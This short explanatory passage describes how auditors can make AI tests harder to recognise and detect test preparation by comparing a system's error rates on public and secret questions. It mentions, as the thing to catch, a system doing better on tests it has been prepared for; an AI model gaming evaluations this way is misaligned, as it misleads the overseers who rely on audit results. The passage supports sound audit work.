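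Auditors can make tests harder to recognise by writing new questions, mixing them with ordinary requests and using accounts with a normal history. They can also compare a system's error rate on public questions with its error rate on secret ones of similar difficulty. If it gets 2% of the public questions wrong and 10% of the secret ones, the supplier has probably prepared for the test. Secret questions make the audit itself harder for outsiders to check, but auditors can publish each set, with the answers and grades, after its last use.
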